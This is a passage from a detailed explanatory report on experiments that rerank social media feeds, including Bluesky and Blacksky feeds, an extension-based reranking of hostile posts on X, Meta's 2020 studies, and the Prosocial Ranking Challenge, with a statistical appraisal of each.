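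The company also hosts most accounts. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier finding that its servers held 98.9% of users' data in 2024. Bluesky says in its transparency report that third parties run most of the network's thousands of hosting servers, but this seems to count servers rather than accounts, and many of those servers may hold only a few accounts. In the same report, Bluesky describes itself as the largest host of accounts and the default way into the network.

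Bluesky cannot delete posts from accounts hosted by another organization, but it can label them as taken down, according to the newsletter article *Bluesky, censorship and country-based moderation*. Users who object can switch to an app with different moderation. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports that users of Bluesky's own app cannot opt out of the labelers Bluesky runs to comply with the laws of Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil. Only the labelers for Germany, Turkey and Brazil had issued any labels.

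Blacksky, a project led by the developer Rudy Fraser, grew out of feeds for Black users and is trying to replace these layers one at a time. *List of our services* includes a relay that Blacksky's developers wrote from scratch, so its feeds can keep receiving posts without Bluesky's relay. Blacksky's app is a modified copy of Bluesky's, with Blacksky's own feeds and moderation as the defaults. The group's code pages, under the name Blacksky Algorithms, also contain a modified version of the software that assembles feeds for display.

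Blacksky shows that a community can build a largely independent service, but few of its users have left Bluesky's servers. In a discussion on New Public, a newsletter about online communities, the project claimed more than 2 million users of its feeds and moderation service. The Nexus of Privacy's *This is what solidarity looks like* counted only hundreds of people with accounts on Blacksky's server. Blacksky relies largely on community donations, so it has the same funding problem as individual feed creators, and more equipment to maintain.

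It is technically possible to use the network without any of Bluesky's infrastructure, and the newsletter *Bluesky Report* wrote in mid-2025 that the first few people were doing so. Everyone else's choice of feed still depends on the company, which could change the app's defaults or promote its own feed more heavily.

### Lessons for closed platforms

Bluesky's users posted 1.41 billion times in 2025, or nearly 4 million times a day, which is less than a hundredth of the estimated volume on X. For You shows that one person with a powerful home computer can rank the posts of a mid-sized network, but this is little evidence of what it would cost to do the same for X. Privacy would also be a much bigger obstacle on Facebook than on Bluesky, where outside feeds use public posts and so mostly avoid Keller's objection that a user's friends never agreed to share their posts with an outside company.

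The evidence on demand is harder to interpret. Bluesky attracts people who are interested in alternatives to the large platforms, so even fewer people might choose an outside feed on Facebook. But when Quelle and Bovet studied Bluesky, its default feed showed recent posts from accounts the user followed. Facebook's default is designed to hold users' attention, which might give them stronger reasons to replace it. The evidence on money is clearer. If feed creators struggle to cover their costs on a network that welcomes them, they would probably do worse on one that tried to keep them out.

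Researchers also cannot learn from Bluesky how a closed platform ranks posts. Brady and colleagues tested their own imitation of an engagement-based feed, which may differ considerably from the systems that X and Meta use. Their experiment is good evidence of what that kind of ranking can do to a feed, but anyone who wants to study X's feed has to work with X itself.

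## The 2024 experiment that reordered feeds on X

In the summer of 2024, researchers used a browser extension to reorder volunteers' X feeds for a week without the company's cooperation. They moved hostile political posts up or down and measured whether this changed how the volunteers felt about the opposing party. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports a change of a little over two degrees on a feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

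Researchers who want to change a feed and measure the effects have usually needed the platform's help. In *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, Tucker and Allen point out that platforms rarely agree to help, and that later changes to a platform can make the findings out of date. The extension lets researchers run experiments without the platform's help, but their findings can still become outdated.

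### From X's servers to the screen

When someone opens X in a browser, the page requests posts from X's servers and receives a batch of about 35, five of them advertisements. The 2024 preprint of the study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describes what the extension did with each batch.

1. The extension intercepted the batch. It replaced the browser function that the page uses to fetch data, so it received the posts before the page could display them. It did this only for "For You", the feed that X's ranking system builds.
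2. The extension passed the batch to the team's own server, where a small language model picked out the political posts. The definition was broad and included social issues and current events. This took about half a second and meant that a larger, slower model didn't have to read everything.
3. The server sent the political posts to GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, which checked each one for eight hostile or antidemocratic traits.
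4. The server moved posts with at least four of the traits and returned the new order.
5. The page displayed the result as if it had come straight from X. The whole process added about three seconds when a participant first opened the feed, during which X's own loading symbol kept turning.

The eight traits were dislike of the other party's supporters, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to cooperation between the parties, distrust of people in general, reluctance to mix with the other party's supporters, and skepticism of facts that favor the other party. The team took the list from an earlier study of threats to American democracy. They had already checked that the model's ratings matched those of trained human raters about as closely as the raters' own ratings matched one another.

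A post that combined dislike, distrust, social distance and bias about facts could reach the threshold without attacking democracy. These four traits tended to appear together, and three of them were the most common traits overall. The software therefore probably moved more posts that expressed contempt for the other party than posts that called for violence or election-rigging.

The table shows how the software would treat a made-up feed of eight posts for someone assigned to see less hostile content. The software moved each hostile post down by (position × number of traits × 10) places.

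| Original place | Post | Traits found | New place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Football score | Not political | 1 |
| 2 | Senator's plan to repair bridges | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Call to jail the other party's leaders | 5 | 153 |
| 4 | Photo of a friend's dog | Not political | 3 |
| 5 | Criticism of a tax bill | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | Claim that the other party's voters are liars whom nobody should befriend | 4 | 246 |
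| 7 | Soup recipe | Not political | 5 |
| 8 | Cartoon mocking a candidate, captioned "Sums it up" | Not political | 6 |

The call to jail politicians moves down 3 × 5 × 10 = 150 places, and the attack on voters moves down 6 × 4 × 10 = 240. The team wanted posts with more traits to be harder to reach, but the formula also multiplies by the starting position, so the attack on voters falls further despite having fewer traits. The cartoon gets no penalty because the software read only text, including quoted posts and link previews, and the caption doesn't reveal any of the traits. It rises two places as the hostile posts above it move down.

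Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, stressed in Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power* that the team "didn't remove anything", since deleting posts could raise concerns about censorship. A participant who scrolled far enough in one sitting would have found the call to jail politicians at place 153. But the median participant saw 94 posts in a whole day, so most people would never have reached it, and for them moving the post down was almost the same as removing it.

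### Borrowed posts

Increasing people's exposure to hostile content was harder, because an extension can delay a post that X has sent but cannot show one that X has held back. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to the method by the same team, explains that the posts available for reordering are those the platform's ranking has already favored. If that ranking rewards engagement, the pool may contain little except highly engaging posts, and researchers who want to promote quieter ones may find none.

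The guide describes several partial solutions. The extension can scroll ahead in the background to collect more of the user's own feed. Researchers can monitor accounts that are likely to post suitable material, although buying the data may be expensive. They can write new posts, but must then imitate working like, reply and share buttons, because a broken button might change how people behave. They can also transfer real posts from another user's feed.

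Piccardi and colleagues added hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds. Their server stored every post X had recommended to anyone in the study. For each addition, it looked for posts that the person had not yet seen and that X had recommended in the past 24 hours to participants who supported the same party. It then picked one at random from the 100 with the most hostile traits and inserted it at a random place in the feed. In the made-up feed, a stranger's hostile post might appear fourth and push the dog post to fifth, but all eight original posts would stay in order. The server repeated this roughly every 30 posts as the person scrolled.

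This kept the added posts genuine and recent, but X might not have built the resulting feed itself. X had chosen each borrowed post for someone else, who shared the participant's party but might have had no other interests in common. The guide also warns that transferring posts can expose private material, which is similar to Keller's concern about friends who never agreed to share their posts with an outside service.

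Without the inventory, the team also could not tell whether X's ranking had made the feed more or less hostile than the candidate posts.

### Two trials over ten days

The team recruited American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans from two online survey panels between July 7 and August 14, 2024. During those weeks, a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump, and Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race. In a trial run, the extension checked about 180 posts in each volunteer's feed. The team excluded about a quarter of the volunteers because less than 5% of their posts were political. Participants received $20 and a daily reminder to look at X. They had to use a desktop browser, as did participants in the longer experiment by Stray and colleagues.

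Of about 1,660 people who enrolled, 1,256 finished. Two-thirds were Democrats. The team had randomly assigned people to one of two parallel trials, and within each trial to a treated or control group. Of those who finished, 727 were in the trial that reduced hostile content and 529 were in the trial that increased it. Everyone kept their normal feed for the first three days as a baseline. For the next seven days, the treated groups saw altered feeds, while the control groups' posts went through the same scoring and delay but stayed in X's order.

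Participants rated the opposing party before the trial and again the day after it. They also answered short surveys inside the feed, which looked like posts with a yellow background and had a slider for feelings toward the opposing party or for emotions such as anger. The extension placed these surveys where hostile posts had been or would have been. It did the same in the control groups, so answering the surveys could not explain a difference between the groups.

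During the baseline days, 10.6% of the posts people viewed were hostile, or about 17 of an average 158 posts a day. Compared with the control group, the treatment cut hostile posts by 91.2% in one trial and raised them by 23.1% in the other. This means the first treated group saw roughly 15 fewer hostile posts a day, and the second saw roughly 4 more.

### Warmer, colder and briefly angrier

The table gives the difference between the treated and control groups on each scale, all of which run from 0 to 100. The 95% confidence intervals show the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

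| Outcome | Less hostile content | More hostile content |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party, day after the trial | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth toward the other party, while scrolling | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, while scrolling | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, while scrolling | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

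These exact figures come from the preprint. The abstract of the *Science* version gives the same number of participants and reports shifts in warmth of more than 2 degrees in both directions and changes in negative emotions only while people were scrolling. The team detected no difference between Democrats and Republicans.

The evidence that hostile posts affect feelings toward the other party is fairly strong. People in two separate trials moved in opposite directions, as the team had predicted, and two kinds of survey gave consistent results. The size of the effect is much less certain. Both intervals for the final survey come close to zero, and a repeat of the experiment could plausibly find a shift of half a degree or of four. The most surprising result, that adding about 4 posts a day did as much as removing 15, is therefore also hard to interpret. The added posts may have been more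 potent, since the software drew them from the most hostile available, but with intervals this wide, the true effects may not be equal.

Participants seem unlikely to have changed their answers because they guessed what the researchers wanted. About 74% reported noticing no effect of the extension on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the team had not made.

Jia said a two-degree shift was comparable to three years of change in Americans' feelings toward the other party. The comparison makes an unfamiliar scale easier to judge, but it can mislead because the national change accumulated across the population and has lasted, while the experiment's final survey took place one day after a week of treatment. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, said in Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization* that the effects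 might fade or compound over time.

The study also measured only part of affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and toward the opposing one. According to the data files that Piccardi and colleagues (2025) released with the paper, participants rated both parties before the trial but only the opposing party after it. The gap would have narrowed by more than two degrees if people who saw fewer hostile posts also cooled slightly toward their own party, but not at all if they warmed to both parties equally.

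The emotional effects seem to have been short-lived. There was no significant difference in anger or sadness in the final survey, and neither treatment affected how calm or excited people felt at any point. However, people in that survey had to recall, on a five-point scale, how often they had felt each emotion over the past week. This measure might have missed differences that a slider in the feed could pick up.

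### Would a calmer feed cost X anything?

In the preprint, Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant change in how often people visited X, how long they stayed, or how much they posted, replied, liked or shared. They suggested that a platform could therefore reduce hostility with little effect on its business.

The data don't support so strong a conclusion. In the trial with less hostile content, treated participants liked 4.15% of the posts they viewed, against 4.96% in the control group. In the trial with more hostile content, they liked 5.46%, against 4.48%. Chance could explain both differences, but the trials were too small to rule out a fall of a sixth in likes, which would matter a great deal to X. The team acknowledged that a larger study might detect an effect, though it expected any effect to be small. The preprint's abstract included the finding about engagement,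 but the abstract in *Science* does not.

The preprint also reports that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. This is a reason to doubt that hostility itself keeps people on X. If the pattern holds generally, a ranking system built around engagement might favor political posts as a whole, and so show users more hostility, without favoring the most hostile posts in particular.

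### What the experiment could not test

Both the treated and control groups received posts that X's ranking system had chosen, and they differed only in how many hostile ones they saw. The experiment therefore showed that a ranking system can make people feel warmer or colder toward the other party by showing them fewer or more hostile posts. It did not test whether X's system makes people colder than some other feed would, or the claim in Scientific American's headline that algorithms "really do create political polarization".

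The team also could not study what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once. If hostile posts reached fewer people across X, their authors might write fewer or look for ways around the classifier. The guide acknowledges that a browser extension used by scattered volunteers cannot reproduce such effects, because the people around each volunteer still use the ordinary feed.

Deliberately showing people more hostile content also raises an ethical question. Piccardi and colleagues obtained approval from their university's review board and consent from the participants, and argued that they introduced no extra risk because every added post already existed on X. But the treatment made people angrier and sadder while they scrolled. A better defense is that the effect was small, the participants could leave at any time, and the same posts reach other users every day. Extensions like this one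 may also breach a platform's terms of service, which is more of a risk for the researchers than for the volunteers.

### Experiments inside Meta and between X's feeds

Two other groups of researchers changed what people saw in quite different ways. Academics working with Meta changed Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 US election. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that assigned X users to one of the two feeds X already offered.

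| Experiment | What changed | Who controlled the change | What it could test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2020 | The platforms' own feeds, for example to show the newest posts first | Meta, in collaboration with academics | Whether existing users' attitudes change when the usual ranking is altered or switched off |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Which of X's two feeds a person used | The researchers, through a setting open to every user | The effect of X's whole ranking system when switched on or off |
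| Piccardi and colleagues | How many hostile posts a person saw within "For You" | The researchers, through their own extension | The effect of one kind of content |

Meta could rebuild a feed from the full inventory, on phones as well as computers, which no extension can do. But the academics could test only changes that Meta was willing to make. They found that a newest-first feed substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. In other experiments from the same project, showing people less content from like-minded sources or removing reshared posts also had no detectable effect on attitudes.

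In a 2024 critique, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election to limit misinformation, so the comparison group, which kept the ordinary feed, was not seeing what Facebook normally showed. If the changes made that feed less harmful, the experiment would have understated the difference between Facebook's usual ranking and a newest-first feed.

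The critique weakens any claim that Facebook's ranking is harmless in normal times, but it does not show that the usual ranking polarizes people. The newest-first feed still differed greatly from the ordinary one, and attitudes did not change. The dispute shows how much such a study depends on the company. Meta controlled both the experiment and the everyday ranking used as the control, and outsiders cannot repeat the comparison with the normal settings. X could also have changed its ranking during the 2024 experiment, but the change would have affected the treated and control groups alike.

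The 2024 results are easier to reconcile with Meta's than an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre suggested in calling them a direct challenge. A newest-first feed changes almost everything at once, and may replace some hostile posts with others. Moving only hostile posts is a much more targeted treatment. As Piccardi (2025) argues in *Down-ranking Polarizing Content Lowers Emotional Temperature on Social Media*, many kinds of ranking lie between engagement and pure chronology, so a null result for chronology is little evidence about the rest.

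### Why switching off may come too late

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that Meta's null result may have another explanation, which is that ranking had already influenced people and the influence remained after the researchers switched ranking off. To examine this, they needed people who were not already using a ranked feed. X let users choose between "For You", which was ranked, and "Following", which at the time showed posts from followed accounts with the newest first. Before the experiment, 76% of the participants used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one.

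The researchers randomly assigned participants to one feed or the other for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 and paid them to stay on it. Some people switched ranking on, some switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they had, so the study could test both changes. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. The team did not need X's cooperation or an extension that changed the feed, but it offered participants an extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Among those who used it, 89% were on their assigned feed.

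Switching ranking on moved people's political opinions to the right. Among participants who had started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those assigned to "For You" considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Across all the questions on policy and current events, they moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching ranking off had no comparable effect, though about three times as many people took part in that comparison.

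The recorded feeds suggest a reason. "For You" promoted conservative posts and political activists, and demoted traditional news outlets. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative accounts (11.7% against 8.0%), and a chronological feed still shows posts from the accounts a user follows. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, a 2026 modeling study, found that a chronological feed lowered engagement and spread it more evenly among accounts that users already followed. The model let users see only accounts they had previously reposted, so it could not show them discovering new ones, but it illustrates how past choices can limit the effect of switching off ranking.

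According to a press release reproduced in Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not switch anyone's ranking on and then off again. They inferred persistence from long-standing "For You" users, whose opinions and followed accounts changed little after they switched to the chronological feed. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the study may also have been more open to influence from a ranked feed than most users.

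Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarization in either direction. This counts against the idea that X's ranking as a whole was making Americans more hostile to the other party in 2023. The result does not contradict the 2024 experiment, since the two feeds may have contained similar amounts of hostile content, or people may have adjusted over seven weeks when one week was too short to do so. Researchers could check the first possibility by scoring the recorded posts from both feeds for the eight traits that Piccardi and colleagues used.

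## The Prosocial Ranking Challenge on Facebook, X and Reddit

Piccardi and colleagues tested one way of reordering posts on one platform for a week. A larger group, led by Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to compare several rankings over months. In 2024 the group held a contest for new rankings, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and tested five of them on Facebook, X and Reddit around that year's US presidential election. In March 2026 it reported that affective polarization fell slightly, by 0.027 standard deviations on a survey index. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties on the feeling thermometer narrowed by about 1.5 degrees.

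### From 21 entries to five rankings

Stray and colleagues opened the Prosocial Ranking Challenge in January 2024 with $60,000 in prizes. Anyone could submit a program that reordered a batch of posts, and the program could also remove posts or add new ones. Entrants had to explain which outcome their ranking would change and why the change would be large enough to measure. They also had to avoid driving people to quit, because the groups would no longer be comparable if more people left one than another. The organizers received 21 entries and chose eight finalists, but had money to test only five rankings.

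Three of the five came from finalists. A team that does not appear among the eight finalists built the other two using software from Google's Jigsaw unit, so the five are not simply the contest's best entries. The finalists' untested ideas included demoting links to unreliable news sites and warning users to stop scrolling once the good posts ran out.

The five rankings worked as follows:

- *Uprank Bridging* moved posts and comments up if Jigsaw's software gave them high scores for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. It added and removed nothing, but the average item moved by about 30% of the length of its batch, or 15 places in a batch of 50.
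- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* used the same six scores and subtracted points for hostile or manipulative writing, such as insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage. It also only reordered what the platform had sent.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts about political and social issues with posts that a language model, GPT-4o-mini, expected both average Democrats and average Republicans to find valuable, interesting and engaging. If political and social posts made up less than 15% of a batch, it added more.
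- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of each batch with posts that contradicted stereotypes about the parties, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician. It also drew on posts that users would probably disagree with from sources they usually agreed with, and the reverse.
- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 outlets that two rating services considered reliable, matched to topics already in the user's feed. These made up at most 15% of a person's daily posts, with half the selection weight on moderate outlets and a quarter each on left-leaning and right-leaning ones.

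The two Jigsaw-based rankings can treat the same post very differently. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* used this formula:

score = constructive average − ½ × manipulation average − ½ × toxicity average

Suppose a well-argued but insulting post scores 0.6 for constructive qualities, 0.4 for manipulation and 0.5 for toxicity. Its total is 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.25 = 0.15, so it ranks below a bland post that scores 0.3 for constructive qualities and zero for the other two. *Uprank Bridging* does not penalize the insults, so it ranks the well-argued post first.

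### Three months by the last survey

The browser extension worked much like the one Piccardi and colleagues used. All participants kept their normal feeds for at least two weeks. The two Jigsaw-based rankings then started on September 6, 2024. The other three started on X and Reddit on October 5 and 6, and on Facebook only on October 21, because the software was late.

Participants answered surveys when they joined, in the week before the election, and between January 10 and 20. The extension ran until February, so the trial lasted about six months, but the survey results reflect a shorter exposure to the rankings. When the last survey began, the Jigsaw-based rankings had been running for 18 weeks. The other three had been running for 14 weeks on X and Reddit and less than 12 on Facebook.

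Stray and colleagues argue that six months was probably long enough to capture lasting effects, since users take roughly three months to adjust to a new ranking. But for three of the five rankings, the last survey took place barely three months in.

### Results for each ranking

The polarization index combined thermometer ratings of both parties with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each. The experience index covered whether people had recently made meaningful connections on a platform, learned something useful, or seen things that upset them or seemed bad for the world. The table compares each ranking with the control group. Results in bold are statistically significant at the 5% level.

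| Ranking | Polarization (SD) | User experience (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
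| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as reported | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | **−0.37** | **+0.32** | **−0.20** |

All five estimates show a decrease in polarization, but they are not independent because every ranking was compared with the same control group. If the control group became slightly more hostile by chance, all five rankings would appear to reduce polarization. The table also doesn't show which ranking is best. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's paper, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, acknowledges that the study had too few participants to distinguish the rankings from one another. *Diverse Approval*'s weak result may also be due to GPT-4o-mini's guesses about what Democrats and Republicans would value, which nobody had systematically checked.

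About half of the fall in the index came from people warming to the other party, and half from people cooling toward their own. Neither half is significant by itself. Cooling toward one's own party is a debatable benefit, though the standard definition of affective polarization counts it as one. It also complicates the team's comparison with Piccardi and colleagues' figure of 2.1 degrees, which covers only warmth toward the other party.

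Stray and colleagues detected no change in most other outcomes, including well-being, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other party's support for violence, and knowledge of the news. Even *Add News* did not improve people's ability to tell real headlines from altered ones. Short surveys inside the feed also showed no effect, though few people answered them. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

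People also reported a slightly worse experience, mostly with *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*. The team suggests that news about the other side can be depressing, and that the inserted posts may have replaced ones people valued. Replacing posts can't be the whole explanation, because *Diverse Approval* also did this and had almost no effect on experience. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* reduced polarization about as much as *Add News* did without detectably worsening people's experience, so it is the better candidate for further testing.

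### Can a trial of this size detect 0.027?

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the organizers expected about 1,500 people per group, enough to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations with 80% probability. The effect they reported is about a quarter of that size. In the public plan the team filed before the trial, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), the field for the smallest effect the trial could detect is blank.

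The simplest analysis would compare the average answers of treated people and controls after the trial. With 6,980 treated people and 2,729 controls, the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the result, would be:

√(1/6,980 + 1/2,729) ≈ 0.023 standard deviations

An effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.063 here, to have an 80% chance of being detected. Since only 53% of participants answered a follow-up survey, the threshold for this analysis would be about 0.087, and the analysis would usually miss an effect of 0.027.

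Repeated surveys help because much of the variation between people's answers is stable. One person may rate the parties 70 degrees apart in every survey, and another 10 degrees apart. That spread makes a difference of 1.5 degrees hard to detect by simply comparing the treated and control groups. Stray and colleagues instead measured how much each person's answers changed, and subtracted the average change in the control group. If the average gap between the parties fell from 41 to 40 degrees among treated people but rose from 41 to 41.5 among controls, the estimated effect would be −1.5 degrees. Subtracting the controls' change also removes the influence of events that affected everyone, such as the election.

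This helps more when people's answers are more consistent over time. If r is the correlation between a person's answers in two surveys, the variance of the change is 2(1 − r) times the variance of a single answer. The method does not reduce the variance when r is 0.5, but at 0.8 it cuts the variance by 60% and the standard error by 37%. A second follow-up survey averages out more of the noise.

The units also make the effect look smaller than it is, because the index averages four standardized answers and an average varies less than its parts. On the thermometer alone, the fall was 1.48 degrees, or 0.042 of the standard deviation of 35 degrees.

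The standard error on the index was 0.012, so the trial could reliably detect an effect of about 0.034 or larger. The reported effect was smaller, at 0.027. If that were the true effect, it would reach significance in only about 60% of trials like this one. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.003 to 0.051, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The evidence for the better-known figure of 1.5 degrees is weaker, and on its own that result narrowly misses the usual 5% significance threshold.

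The number of outcomes is another reason for caution. Beknazar-Yuzbashev lists ten primary outcomes. Even if the rankings had affected none of them, ten independent tests at the 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. A strict correction divides that threshold by ten, to 0.005. The worsening of user experience meets the stricter threshold, with a p-value of about 0.002, but the fall in polarization does not, with a p-value of about 0.02. However, four of the five rankings aimed to reduce polarization, so the team did not pick that outcome from the list afterward. The evidence favors a small real effect on polarization, but another trial could easily fail to find it.

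### Who stayed until the end

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Installed the extension | 17,095 |
| Also completed the first survey | 16,823 |
| Also kept the extension for at least a week | 9,386 |
| Answered the survey before the election | 5,700 |
| Answered the final survey | 3,739 |

The treated and control groups used in the calculation above add up to 9,709, not 9,386, because they include about 320 people who kept the extension for a week but did not complete the first survey. The polarization result is based on the roughly 5,000 people who answered at least two surveys, the minimum needed to measure a change.

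Participant dropout doesn't seem to have biased the comparison. Nobody's feed changed during the first two weeks, so the rankings can't have driven away the thousands who left in the first few days. Stray and colleagues suspect that many of them left because they misunderstood when they would be paid. Later, the treatment and control groups answered the follow-up surveys at almost the same rate. But those who stayed may be more patient or more interested in research than most social media users, and may react differently to the rankings.

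About 62% of the participants were Democrats. This probably did little to distort the average effect on polarization, which was similar for Democrats and other participants. But the decline in user experience appeared mainly among Democrats, so a more conservative sample might have reported a smaller decline.

### What happened to time on the platforms

Stray and colleagues claim in their paper's title to reduce polarization "without sacrificing engagement". In their pooled results, people spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. They say they do not know why X differed.

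These changes are small in absolute terms but larger as percentages, because the extension recorded only a few minutes of use a day on each site. Use fell by about 6.5% on Facebook and changed by about 11% on both X and Reddit, in opposite directions. A company that sells advertising would take a 6.5% fall seriously. The result supports the narrower claim that a less polarizing feed does not necessarily reduce use on every platform.

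The pooled figures for time also appear to describe only two of the five rankings. They almost exactly match the supplement's figures for the two Jigsaw-based rankings alone. For X, the average of the five estimates in the table is +0.13 minutes, well below the reported +0.32. The likely cause is the statistical model, which compares people who are the same number of days past the start of their treatment. It sets most of the control group's start dates in September, when only the Jigsaw-based rankings began, so the three rankings that began in October had few controls for comparison. The polarization estimate does not have this problem, since everyone took the surveys at the same time and the average of the five rankings, 0.026, is almost the same as the pooled result.

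### Hiding toxic posts altogether

Some of the same researchers have tested a cruder tool, an extension that hides toxic posts and comments. It uses software that predicts what share of human raters would call a text rude, disrespectful or likely to drive someone out of a discussion.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people and recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for two weeks. For the next six weeks, a browser extension hid anything that more than 30% of readers were predicted to find toxic from a randomly chosen group, removing 7% of what they would have seen. Their overall engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations and their time on Facebook by 9.2%, while they spent 22% more time on a set of other websites. The average toxicity of what they wrote also fell, by 30% on Facebook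 and 25% on Twitter.

The fall in engagement doesn't mean people preferred the toxic feed. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that those who saw more toxic posts were more likely to open the comments, but there was also some evidence that they would want more money to read hateful posts again. People may click on a hostile post out of curiosity and still wish they hadn't seen it.

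A newer trial casts doubt on whether hiding such posts benefits the people who would have seen them. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) enrolled 1,394 users of Facebook, X and Reddit in two waves, one during the 2024 campaign and one in 2025. After six weeks, users with filtered feeds had symptoms of anxiety and depression 0.15 standard deviations worse than the control groups. At the start, 31% of the whole sample had at least moderate symptoms, and with filtering that share rose by 12 percentage points relative to controls.

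Unlike the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the trial included a control group for whom the extension hid a similar number of posts at random. This group's symptoms did not worsen, so the harm seems to come from losing toxic posts rather than from a disrupted feed. The researchers' main explanation is loneliness. Hostile posts often come from friends or political allies, so hiding them removes part of what those people are talking about. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from personal acquaintances.

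The result needs replication before anyone designs a policy around it. The main analysis included only 664 people, fewer than half of those enrolled, and the effect could plausibly be as small as 0.05 standard deviations. The loneliness finding comes from 342 survey responses. The effect is also surprisingly large. Earlier experiments found that quitting Facebook for several weeks improved well-being by only 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations, yet hiding about 8% of posts on a computer appeared to cause harm larger than that benefit. In the result's favor, both waves gave similar results, and symptoms were still elevated after twelve weeks.

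Stray and colleagues found no sign of such harm from *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic*, and their estimate for well-being was precise enough to make an effect of 0.15 very unlikely. They asked about cheerfulness, calm and rest instead of clinical symptoms, so the two findings are not directly comparable. But moving a friend's angry post down the feed may harm the user less than removing it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest other mild alternatives, such as labeling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them, or treating posts from friends more leniently than those from public figures.

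### The price of a test

At the launch, Stray and colleagues estimated that recruiting and paying enough people to test one ranking would cost about $50,000. Recruitment and payments eventually cost more than $400,000, or over $80,000 per ranking. More than four-fifths of the money went to finding participants, and the rest to paying them for surveys. The team screened over 250,000 people, and 3.7% of them ended up in the sample. Each participant who reached the final survey cost at least $107, not counting the cost of the engineers who built and maintained the software.

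Finding out which ranking works best would cost much more. To reliably detect an effect of 0.027 for a single ranking, the team would need roughly three and a half times as many people in both that ranking's group and the control group. Repeating the whole trial at that scale would cost about $1.4 million in recruitment at the same price per person. Even with that money, the team might not find enough participants, since it says it nearly exhausted the capacity of the US consumer research industry for a few weeks. A platform can assign millions of existing users to different rankings without recruiting anyone.

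### No access to phone apps

Browser extensions can't alter phone apps, where most people use social media, so the Prosocial Ranking Challenge accepted only people who used Chrome and did at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer. Even these participants used social media mostly outside the experiment. The extension recorded an average of about eight and a half minutes a day across the three sites, while half the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media of all kinds.

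Because the rankings did not cover phones, the treatment was weak, which probably made the effects smaller. People who browse mainly on computers may also react differently from those who use only apps, which could bias the estimates in either direction. Participants who disliked the altered feed might also have switched to their phones. In the earlier toxicity trial, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues checked this with Twitter data and found that treated people posted less from their phones too, so switching does not seem to explain the fall in engagement.

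### Would a change for everyone do more?

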